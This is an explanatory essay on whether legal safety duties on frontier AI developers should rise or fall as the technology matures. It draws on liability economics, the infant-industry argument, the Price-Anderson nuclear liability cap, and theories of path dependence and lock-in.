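# Should Safety Obligations on AI Developers Rise or Fall as the Technology Matures?

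## What it means for obligations to rise or fall as a technology matures

A safety obligation is a legal duty to test a product, disclose facts about it, obtain approval for it, follow a safety standard, or pay for the harm it does. Governments place such duties on the makers of many products, and legislators in several countries have begun to place them on frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Much of the debate concerns how strict these duties should be, but a separate question is how their strictness should change over time. Some people would start with light rules, so that a young industry can grow and everyone can learn from use, and tighten them later. Others would start with strict rules, because early choices are hard to undo and the possible harm grows with capability. Both sides use the words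 "strict" and "mature", each of which has several meanings.

### The forms of obligation

A testing duty makes a developer examine a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses. A disclosure duty makes it tell a regulator or the public about test results, accidents or plans. An approval duty bars it from proceeding until a regulator agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval as a system of licences and certificates that clears a product for development, production and marketing, modelled on the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The builder of a nuclear reactor, for instance, needs one permission to construct it and another to run it. A safety standard specifies how a company must build or operate its product, whether or not it also needs a regulator's prior approval.

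Standards also differ in precision, which is easily confused with strictness. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a named procedure. They recommend that regulators begin mainly with principles and probably move towards rules, on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. Obligations would then become more specific but not necessarily stricter, because a broad principle under close oversight can require more than a precise rule that any company can satisfy. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight from the start.

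Requirements for testing and approval before release are prior rules, duties that a developer must meet before it builds or releases a product. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell illustrates the difference with restaurant fires in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. An inspector who checks every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under the negligence rule, an owner pays for harm only after failing to take due care, and a court investigates only after a fire. With sprinklers in place, the expected cost of checking is therefore 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Owners still install the sprinklers, because without them they face expected damages of 4% of $100,000, or $4,000.

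The threat of liability weakens if the owner could never pay the damages, or if victims could not prove what caused their loss. An earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), lists four factors that decide between liability and prior regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The injurer's ability to pay would favour prior regulation for an AI accident large enough to bankrupt its developer.

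One form of obligation can tighten while another loosens, so a claim that AI rules "became stricter" is unclear unless it specifies which rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting developers seek certification from private bodies that the government licenses and audits. A certified developer would have to meet safety and security standards, and in return would be shielded from tort liability, the ordinary civil duty to pay damages, when other people misuse its models. Whether its total burden rises or falls depends on how likely it was to lose such lawsuits. Different forms of obligation can also reinforce each other. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law.

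### Four meanings of maturity

A technology's maturity can mean its age, how much people know about its harms, its capability and scale of use, or the strength of the industry that makes it. These four often advance together, but they have not done so with AI.

At the end of 2026, general-purpose AI is young if maturity is measured by age, since mass use began with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. It is not young if maturity is measured by the strength of the industry. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) describes actors whose resources and capabilities may rival those of states. The technology's capability and use are both high and still growing, but knowledge of its harms is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, finds that crime and misuse, false information and failures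 in critical systems have already done real damage, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. A legislator who supports light rules for young technologies can therefore argue for them here, but one who supports them for weak industries cannot.

Claims about timing often shift between these meanings. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", a claim that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes and disputes. A year later, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argued that AI was already so widely deployed that strict regulation would mostly restrict good uses, such as scientific research, without removing the wasteful or malicious ones. The two claims are compatible because the first is about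 the stage of development and the second is about the scale of use. But someone who accepted both would have found no moment at which strict rules were right. It is fair to ask anyone who argues from timing what date or event would change their mind.

### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

"Should obligations rise?" can mean either whether duties on the most capable models should grow from year to year, or whether duties on a given level of capability should grow or shrink as that level becomes familiar.

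Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the answers may differ. As hardware and methods improve, a developer who spends the same amount on computation can train a better-performing model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Training a model to a given level of performance also costs less, which they call the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy; in 2021 it cost $5. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new and possibly dangerous capability first, and many others reach it later.

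Obligations at any fixed level of capability can fall over time while obligations at the frontier rise, provided that each step up in capability adds more duties than familiarity has removed. Suppose a company needs approval to train a frontier model at capability level 10 this year. Two years later, a company training a level 10 model might only have to disclose it, while a company training a model at the new frontier, level 14, would need both approval and outside testing.

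The case for relaxing duties on older capabilities is that testers know what such models do and defenders have had time to prepare. But the access effect weakens this case, because by then more people, including careless and malicious ones, can train such a model. Pilz and colleagues single out capabilities that favour attack over defence, perhaps in biotechnology, and urge governments to respond to these early and prepare ways to restrict their spread. For such capabilities, better knowledge of the harm might be a reason to keep the duty.

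### Four paths

Obligations can start light and become strict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As capability and risk grow, regulators might then require a risk assessment before each run, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives a different reason for starting light, reporting that many early rules concentrated on transparency and reporting because both the technology and its governance were new. If rules start light because regulators know little, what they learn later could justify either more duties or fewer.

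Obligations can also start strict, with required approval or even a ban, and loosen as reassuring evidence arrives. The usual precedent is the 1970s moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists combine from different organisms.

A third possibility is that obligations stay constant. Negligence liability comes close to this, because its legal test does not change. In practice, however, courts expect more care as knowledge of a danger spreads, and potential damages grow with the harm a product can do.

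On the conditional path, duties change when a stated trigger occurs, such as a test result or an accident. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends tests before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance, with regular reassessment as evidence builds up. One simple trigger is a compute threshold, which applies a duty to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A conditional law may follow any of the other paths, because it sets the reason for change but the direction depends on events.

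### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of why timing is hard in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reproduces the passage in which he observed that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge did not write that late control is impossible, though retellings sometimes imply that he did.

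The dilemma can support either waiting or acting early, depending on whether one worries more about ignorance or entrenchment. Eguiluz and colleagues use it to argue for acting early, in defence of the European Union's AI Act. The weight of each concern varies by technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. Regulators understood the risks early when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as pollution from burning fuel. They had strong control when a small number of competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities, as in nuclear power. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depended on how people responded to a product, and with technologies too diffuse to define, among which the article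 counts AI. Training frontier models is arguably a partial exception, because it takes so much money and computation that few companies can do it. This makes training easier to control than the later uses of the models.

Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct. This included keeping several technical options open and favouring choices with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work. The remedy bears directly on the timing of obligations, because a light rule is less risky if the legislature can tighten it within months, as is a strict rule if there is a working procedure for relaxing it.

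*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The problem would persist even if lawmakers knew everything about a technology's effects, because drafting, negotiation and litigation take time. As a result, some products fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Obligations can also change while the law stays the same. As training methods improve, developers can build a model of a given capability with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold gradually exempts more capable models.

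### Theory, history, measurement and current observation

Theory can show exactly which conditions make early strictness or early leniency the better choice, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. In the sprinkler example, Shavell assumes that regulators and courts never err and that each check costs both of them the same. He says these assumptions are not meant to be realistic, and he expects that regulation will sometimes be preferable for reasons outside the model.

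Historical cases show how rules, industry and harm developed together over decades, but there are few of them, and a good outcome may have been luck. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this last point about research with a remote chance of catastrophe, including the early recombinant-DNA work. Nothing terrible happened, which is consistent with both sound judgement and a reckless gamble that paid off.

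Researchers can measure the costs and benefits of rules by estimating statistically what followed when the rules changed, but it is hard to separate a rule's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. Eguiluz and colleagues report that the risk of a fatal accident on a flight was 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959, and 1 in 29 million in the United States or European Union in recent years. They attribute part of the decline to safety regulation, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades. Researchers also can't measure how rules affect disasters that have never occurred, because there is no data on them.

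Studying AI directly avoids having to extrapolate from aircraft or medicines to software, but the record is short and much of it is private. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In the other countries, a low number of reported accidents in a given year is weak evidence that few occurred.

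## The economic case for light early rules: infant industries and learning by doing

The best-known economic argument for treating a young industry leniently comes from trade policy. Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List argued that governments should protect new domestic manufacturers until they could match experienced foreign ones. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all other tariffs but accepted this kind. He observed in *The Principles of Political Economy* that a country often leads in a branch of production only because it started sooner, and that a temporary import duty might let a latecomer acquire the same skill.

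Applied to safety, the infant-industry argument says that testing, approval and liability cost a young industry money when it can least afford them. Lawmakers should therefore soften these duties at first and restore them once the industry has grown. The argument has five premises:

- Costs fall with experience.
- Private investors will not fund the early losses, because rivals would copy the lessons.
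- The relief is temporary.
- The later gains exceed what the relief cost.
- Relief from safety duties is a good way to deliver the help.

### How experience lowers costs

Economists often write the learning curve as c = aQ^(-b), where c is the cost of the latest unit, Q is the number of units the industry has made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast costs fall as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). If cost falls 20% at each doubling, then 2^(-b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. An industry whose first unit costs $100 will then make its second for $80, its fourth for $64 and its eighth for about $51.

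Suppose an established competitor sells the same product for $50. The young industry loses money on each of its first eight units, about $135 in all. It makes a profit from the ninth unit, and by the twenty-fourth it has earned back its losses, ignoring interest. Mill's test requires that the industry eventually survive without help, and this one passes at the ninth unit. Charles Francis Bastable later added a harder test, that the later profits must more than make up for the early losses. Panagariya and Rajagopalan date it to 1887 in *Episode 2* of a podcast on trade. An industry that would sell only twenty units passes Mill's test but fails Bastable's. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) calls the combination the Mill–Bastable test and finds it clear but hard to apply, since the costs and benefits of protection both change as the industry learns.

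Costs do not always fall with experience. The average construction cost of American nuclear plants rose from $161 per kilowatt of capacity in 1968–71 to $2,416 in 1985–86, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 law review note. Overall US prices roughly tripled over that period, so inflation explains only part of the fifteenfold rise.

AI looks more promising on this premise, because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen steeply. But Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall to better hardware and methods, some of which come from outside the AI industry. The infant-industry argument needs costs to fall because the protected firms are producing. If costs fall over time regardless of what the industry produces, a country could get most of the saving by waiting, and regulatory relief would do little to speed it up.

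### Whether investors will bear the early losses

A company that expects to earn back its $135 can borrow against the future profit, so the learning curve alone does not justify any help. Econlib's *Mises Contra Kealey* argues that anyone who believes learning will bring costs down should start the business and accept the early losses.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher and economist, had explained in *The Principles of Political Economy* when that advice fails. He described a pioneer that has to train scarce workers, build up customers, find suppliers and withstand established rivals that cut prices to ruin it. Once the pioneer has solved these problems, newcomers face few of them. In the example above, a newcomer that copied every lesson could start at the ninth unit's cost. Competition would push the price down towards cost, and the pioneer would never recover the $135. An industry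 could therefore be worth creating even though no single investor would gain by doing so.

The premise is questionable for AI. Large developers are raising vast sums in 2026, even though lessons spread from one developer to another and later entrants can train a model of given ability for much less than the first developer spent. Investors evidently expect to keep enough of the gains, through customers, data, computing capacity or a lead of some months, to make the early losses worthwhile. To justify relief, its advocates would have to show that investors are refusing to fund a particular valuable line of AI development because of the cost of safety duties.

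Small developers have a better claim to lighter duties, because they have less access to capital and a fixed cost takes a larger share of their budgets. A $2 million testing programme takes a fifth of a $10 million budget but only 0.02% of a $10 billion one. However, small firms are also the least able to pay for a serious accident, and an injurer's inability to pay is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring prior regulation to liability. A small developer of a low-risk product may deserve lighter duties, but because of the low risk rather than the developer's size.

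### Relief from liability as a subsidy paid by the injured

An ordinary subsidy comes from taxpayers. Relief from liability comes from whoever gets hurt, which makes it a peculiar way to help an industry.

Shavell's restaurant example from the previous section shows the difference. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and reduce the expected harm from fire from $4,000 to $1,000. If the government excused new restaurants from liability, an owner would leave out the sprinklers and save $2,000, while other people would bear an extra $3,000 of expected harm. A $2,000 cash grant would help the owner just as much, and the owner would install the sprinklers because liability would still apply.

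Melitz notes that in trade policy, a production subsidy is generally better than a tariff, because a tariff also distorts what consumers buy. By the same reasoning, a grant is generally better than a waiver of liability, because the waiver also distorts how much care companies take. Governments may still prefer the waiver because it requires no government spending.

A waiver is also hard to fit to the industry's needs. When interest costs are negligible, the ideal subsidy in Melitz's model equals the gap between the current cost of a unit and the cost once learning is complete. If learning in the earlier example stopped at the sixteenth unit, the subsidy would be $59 on the first unit, $23 on the fourth, $10 on the eighth and nothing from the sixteenth onwards. The value of a liability waiver depends instead on how much harm the product might do. As AI systems become more capable and more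 people use them, the possible harm grows, so the same waiver would be worth more to a mature developer than to a new one, whereas Mill wanted protection to shrink over time.

A duty that costs more than the harm it prevents is bad policy whether the industry is old or young, so a legislator can oppose it without the infant-industry argument.

### A temporary cap on nuclear liability

Mill insisted that protection be strictly limited in time and decline in its later years. Free traders replied that governments rarely remove such protection once they have granted it. Sidgwick accepted that experience supported them, but said this was a political argument that didn't refute the economic one. Anyone drafting a law has to deal with the politics too. The Price–Anderson Act, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident, is a good test of the free traders' claim because Congress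 gave it an end date.

In the mid-1950s private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* recounts that they pointed to a 1957 government estimate that a worst-case accident near a large city would kill 3,400 people, seriously injure 43,000 and destroy about $7 billion of property. Insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) gave its aims as protecting the public and encouraging the industry. It required the owner of a large reactor to buy all the private insurance available, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. That sum, $560 million, was 8% of the property damage in the worst-case estimate. The government's promise covered reactors licensed before August 1967, by which time Congress expected the industry to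 be established.

Congress has extended the Act five times.

| Year of law | New reactors covered until | Limit on liability for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | August 1967 | $560 million |
| 1965 | August 1977 | $560 million |
| 1975 | August 1987 | $560 million, rising from 1982 |
| 1988 | 2002 | about $7 billion |
| 2005 | end of 2025 | $13.4 billion (in 2020) |
| 2024 | end of 2065 | $16.3 billion (in 2025) |

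The terms did become harder for the industry. From 1975 Congress moved towards a system in which every owner of a large reactor contributes after a serious accident at any of them. These contributions gradually replaced the government's money, and Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), date the end of the government's share for large reactors to November 1982. That part of the relief declined roughly as Mill had wanted, but the cap on total liability remained. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at an American plant would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether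 victims received any more.

The nuclear industry has not outgrown the cap either. The Congressional Research Service reports that the industry still regards limited liability as a precondition for building any new reactor in the United States. Before the 2025 deadline, its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for another long extension in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*. Mill would have allowed protection only for an industry that could be expected to manage without it "after a time". Supporters of new reactor designs could answer that these are infant industries in their own right, but that reasoning would justify protecting any industry for as long as it keeps inventing things. That would include AI, where developers release new models several times a year.

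The Act's record gives supporters a stronger defence. No accident has yet exhausted the private insurance on a single plant. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments, and the Act assures victims of a fund that they might not get by suing a bankrupt utility. But low payments so far are weak evidence that the Act protects against rare disasters, because they would probably have been low even if the cap were far too generous. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* argues that the cap weakened owners' reasons to invest in safety and to build away from cities. It also points out that victims share a fixed sum, so each receives less when an accident injures more people. People living near a plant therefore subsidise customers who live far from it.

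Expiry dates did not end the relief, though they sometimes forced a debate. A legislative history on the Department of Energy's website (2021) describes long deliberations before the renewals of 1988 and 2005. Authority to cover new reactors ran out in 1987, but existing reactors kept their protection and utilities had stopped ordering new ones, so Congress learned little from the gap about whether the industry needed the cap. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear campaign group, complains in *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* that the 2024 renewal passed without a hearing. Congress has similarly repeatedly extended an originally temporary exemption from passenger-safety rules for crewed spaceflight.

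Temporary relief lasts partly because the industry knows more about its finances than the government does. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection* models an industry that may or may not have reached low costs. The best plan in the model is to reduce protection over time. The government will still want to follow that plan later if it can see the industry's costs, but it will be tempted to depart from it if only the industry knows them. A legislature that gave AI developers temporary relief would have the same difficulty unless it also required them to disclose their costs.

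Congress capped liability in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 but kept reactor licensing strict, so the Act does not show what happens when all safety obligations are light. The same law required an independent safety committee to review every application for a power reactor licence and publish its report, and it required a public hearing on each application. Under these rules utilities ordered six reactors in the 1950s and eighty-eight in the 1960s. That growth is consistent with the view that the liability cap was necessary, but it also shows that a young industry can expand quickly under strict licensing.

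### Whether courts subsidised nineteenth-century industry

Some historians believe that American judges gave industry similar help a century earlier, without any vote in Congress. In *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977), Morton Horwitz argued that eighteenth-century law had protected property owners strictly against damage by others. As railways and factories spread, judges replaced this protection with the negligence rule, under which an injured person could recover only by proving fault. Horwitz called the result a subsidy and held that it put the burden of economic growth on farmers, workers and others with little power. Harvard Law School's summary of the book describes an alliance between lawyers and merchants behind the change.

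Gary Schwartz, a scholar of accident law, disputed this account in a 1981 *Yale Law Journal* article. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* explains that he set out to show that the fault principle was far older than the factories. In a 1616 case he wrote about, the defendant pleaded that he had caused the injury by misfortune and against his will. If English courts were hearing such pleas by then, American judges can hardly have invented the principle to protect railways. Schwartz thought decisions such as *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), which declared that liability generally required fault, mostly stated existing law. Peter Karsten reached a compatible conclusion in 1997. According to Open Casebook, a free online collection of law texts, he found that people suing for negligence in the nineteenth century faced no new obstacles to winning damages.

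The dispute is largely about what the law was before industrialisation, and the older cases are few and hard to interpret. Horwitz's account would give supporters of light early rules a precedent, but an unattractive one, since he meant it as a criticism. It would show that courts shifted costs onto the injured, but not whether industry needed the help. If Schwartz is right, American industry grew without any special relief from accident law, which counts against the claim that young industries need it. Scholars do broadly agree, according to the Manhattan Institute, that the law has made companies pay for more and more kinds of harm since the late 1800s, if not earlier. Around that time, employers began to lose the defences they had long used against injured workers. Obligations on industry therefore rose as it matured, whatever their starting point.

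### Finding hazards by trial and error

Companies also learn about a technology's dangers by making and using it, which is a different reason for light early rules. This reason could apply even to the richest developer, because it does not depend on investors' reluctance or the industry's finances.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until its safety is established. He argued that nobody can list all the hazards of a new technology in advance and that many appear only in use. A society that forbids the trials also loses the knowledge that would have made the technology safer, along with benefits that might have reduced other dangers. When dangers were hard to predict, he therefore preferred to rely on resilience, the ability to notice harm and recover from it.

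Officials worried that passengers on early railways would suffocate at speeds above twenty miles an hour and paid too little attention to exploding boilers, according to *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review. A strict rule based on those fears would have limited speed but done nothing to prevent boiler explosions.

Wildavsky recognised that his argument holds only if the errors are small enough to survive. A boiler explosion was terrible for the people nearby, but engineers could examine the wreckage and build the next boiler differently. Trial and error works badly when one error can do irreversible damage on a large scale, and it gives no warning that such an error is coming. Economists have since formally modelled the trade-off between learning from use and limiting exposure to harm. A long run of small, correctable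 mistakes shows that people can handle small mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that they can handle a hazard that appears only above some level of capability.

AI products differ widely in how easily their mistakes can be corrected. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice harms someone, but its developer can fix it within days. A model that helped a user create a contagious pathogen could cause irreversible harm. The speed of release also matters. Engineers learned about boilers from separate explosions over many years, whereas millions of people can start using an AI model in the same week, all exposed to the same undiscovered flaw. Releasing a model in stages reduces this risk, because the developer can find a flaw among the first thousand users before it reaches the rest.

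People also have to find out that an error occurred and what caused it. The Price–Anderson Act required officials to investigate the causes of any accident likely to require government payments and, with exceptions for secrecy, to publish their findings. Most of the countries that the World Internet Conference examined lacked stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. An argument for light approval rules that relies on learning from use therefore also supports a strict duty to report accidents.

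### Laws that outlast their reasons

Even if early rules do some good, they may be hard to remove once they become harmful. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, centre their case against early AI statutes on this problem. They call statutes "sticky" because once a law is in force, companies plan around it, and people whose work depends on compliance gain an interest in keeping it. They conclude that legislators are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing may be the best choice.

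One of their examples is a California rule on the flammability of furniture. California's market was so large that manufacturers followed the rule nationwide, using flame-retardant chemicals whose health risks became clear only later. Another is the environmental impact statement that US agencies must prepare for major projects. A statement can cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors have found little information on whether the benefits justify it. The Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply even this broad wording to AI.

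Dickinson and Frazier also criticise compute thresholds, such as those in California's bill SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Legislators meant these to cover a few of the largest models, but as computing power grows, they will cover many ordinary ones. Better training methods also let capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for some models and too lenient for others, and both errors will last until the legislature changes it.

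Dickinson and Frazier instead favour the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Courts already decide whether a product had a defective design or whether its user was careless, and a standard such as reasonable care can apply to a technology that nobody foresaw. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. Where a new statute is unavoidable, Dickinson and Frazier want it to be narrow, with a sunset clause that ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it.

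Their position differs from the infant-industry argument because they would keep developers fully liable for harm and object mainly to duties that apply before any harm occurs. This avoids making the injured pay for the industry's growth. But it relies on liability to prevent the worst accidents, where liability is weakest because a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Governments may also limit liability at an industry's request, as Congress did when private nuclear companies faced potential liability for a catastrophe.

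Price–Anderson also shows that relief can be as hard to repeal as regulation. Congress meant the cap on nuclear liability to last ten years and has now extended it to 108. Companies that benefit from a light rule plan around it too, and they have at least as much reason to defend it as compliance officers have to defend a strict one. If laws persist, legislators should be as wary of starting with rules that are too light as with rules that are too strict.

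Policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case for starting with light rules in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), which contrasts two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, an innovation is presumed harmful until shown to be safe. Under "permissionless innovation", developers may proceed without approval, and the law intervenes once there is evidence of harm. His main evidence comes from American communications. For most of the twentieth century, telephone and broadcasting companies needed licences, and the government controlled their prices and lines of business. Thierer blames federal policy in the 1950s for preventing DuMont from becoming a national television network, and viewers then waited some thirty years for Fox. Computing, by contrast, was "born free", in that Apple and Microsoft needed no permit to launch a product. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet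 platforms from most liability for what their users post, extended similar freedom to online services.

The comparison is good evidence that licensing can protect established companies and deprive consumers of choice, but weaker evidence about safety obligations. The communications rules that Thierer describes mostly determined who could compete and at what price, and never getting another television network is a different kind of loss from an accident. Personal computers in the 1970s could do little damage, so an approval system would have prevented little harm. For AI, the history supports the narrower lesson that a safety rule should not let existing developers decide who may enter the market.

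### Early rules that did change

Laws can change, however, and several of the examples in this debate have. The United States rewrote much of its communications law in the 1990s, as Thierer himself recounts. California replaced its flammability test for furniture in 2013, although only after nearly four decades.

The European Union moved much faster with its AI Act. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced plans to revise the Act before all of it had come into force. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* uses this case to reject the idea that lawmakers get only one chance. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that people can change rules as they learn, and that waiting is also a decision, like letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. But they concede that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited. They also note reports that pressure from the US government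 lay behind the revision, so the case shows that a strict early law can change quickly, but not that evidence led to the change.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its nuclear safety rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the Fukushima disaster a year later, in March 2012, by ordering the operators of every American reactor to prepare for floods and earthquakes more severe than the reactor's designers had assumed. In 2019 the NRC dropped some of the stricter requirements that its staff had drafted, because it judged that their benefits did not justify their costs. In March 2026 it approved an alternative licensing route for advanced reactors that differ from existing designs. It has since proposed to abolish the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and to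 rely on specific limits instead.

The NRC could make these changes because its statute sets a broad standard, "adequate protection" of the public, and leaves most details to the regulator. Congress wrote the requirement for public hearings on reactor licences into the statute in 1957, and that has been slower to change. A House subcommittee approved a bill to remove the requirement for hearings that nobody contests only in July 2026. An AI law that set a broad duty and let a regulator adjust the tests and thresholds would probably be easier to correct than one that fixed them in the text.

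That flexibility also makes a rule easier to weaken for bad reasons. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the proposed radiation rule would expose workers and the public to more cancer-causing radiation to save the industry money. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, critics objected that the president had fired an NRC commissioner without cause and that the White House budget office now had to approve the agency's rules.

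## The case for strict early rules: lock-in and rising stakes

People who want strict rules early have two main arguments. The lock-in argument is that early choices of design and business model become hard to reverse, so a technology is easiest to steer at the start. A flexible law is of limited use if the industry can no longer change when the law does. The rising-stakes argument is that failures do more harm as a technology becomes more capable, so safety duties must be in force before the dangerous capabilities arrive.

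Both arguments favour early action, but they imply different paths afterwards. If lock-in is the problem, rules help most at the start, and legislators might relax them later. If rising stakes are the problem, duties should keep growing with capability and need only stay ahead of it.

### How an early choice persists

Many technologies become more valuable as more people use them, because makers learn to improve them and users gain from compatibility. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, analyzed competition between two such technologies. On an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road, a few chance choices can lead everyone to use the same side, which need not be the better one. After that, small inducements for individual drivers to switch will probably fail. Late change is still possible if everyone moves together,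 as when Sweden switched its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967, after years of preparation.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a numerical example from the version of Arthur's article that appeared in 1989. Each new user of technology A or B receives a benefit that depends on how many people already use it:

| Existing users of that technology | Benefit to the next user of A | Benefit to the next user of B |
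|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 80 | 18 | 28 |

B would serve a large population better, but the first user picks A, and each user who picks A makes it more attractive to the next. Suppose a government pays each new user just enough to choose B. If it starts immediately, it pays the first user 6, and the payments shrink to nothing by the twenty-first user, for a total of about 63. If it waits until 100 people use A, the first payment is 16 and the total is about 435. By then the switch is worth making only if more than about 160 further users will come. A safety duty that made A less attractive could close the same gap, but it would also have to be much heavier if it came late.

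The economic historian Paul David identified three conditions that make a choice persist. The parts of a system must fit together, a shared technique must become more useful as more people adopt it, and investments in equipment or skills must be hard to reverse. Puffert shows that railway gauge meets all three. The engineer George Stephenson kept the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that he knew from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

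### Reactors, keyboards and video recorders

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) applied this theory to a technology with serious safety risks. Most power reactors cool the core with ordinary water, or light water, while others use heavy water or gas. By Cowan's account, light water was inferior to other designs and came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market opened, light water had a long head start. Gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine also attributes the outcome largely to factors outside the technology.

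On this account, a regulator that wanted a different kind of reactor had to act in the 1950s. But it is unclear whether light water was a mistake. Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, had long delays with some of them, and then chose a light-water design for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Falling construction costs can't explain why light water stayed dominant in the United States, since the cost of American plants rose steeply from the late 1960s. Trained engineers, established suppliers and familiar licensing procedures are more plausible reasons. The licensing explanation complicates the case for strict early rules, because detailed rules written around one design can help entrench it.

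Other famous examples are weaker. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that people often confuse. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may persist and turn out badly, although nobody could have known this at the time. Or it may persist even though people knew of a better choice and could have made it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but think the third is rare, because someone could profit by preventing it. In Arthur's example, the owner of B could sell cheaply to the first users and recover the money from later ones.

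They use home video recorders as evidence. Sony's Betamax had a lead of about two years in the United States when RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. VHS tapes could record for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape films and football games, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

David's best-known case was the QWERTY keyboard, which he believed had locked out a much faster layout by August Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that Dvorak supervised the US Navy study behind many of the claims for his keyboard, and that the study was rigged in its favour. Other studies found an advantage of 6% at most. Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's explanation that QWERTY won because early typing schools taught touch-typing only on that layout. A choice can depend on historical accident even if it does little harm.

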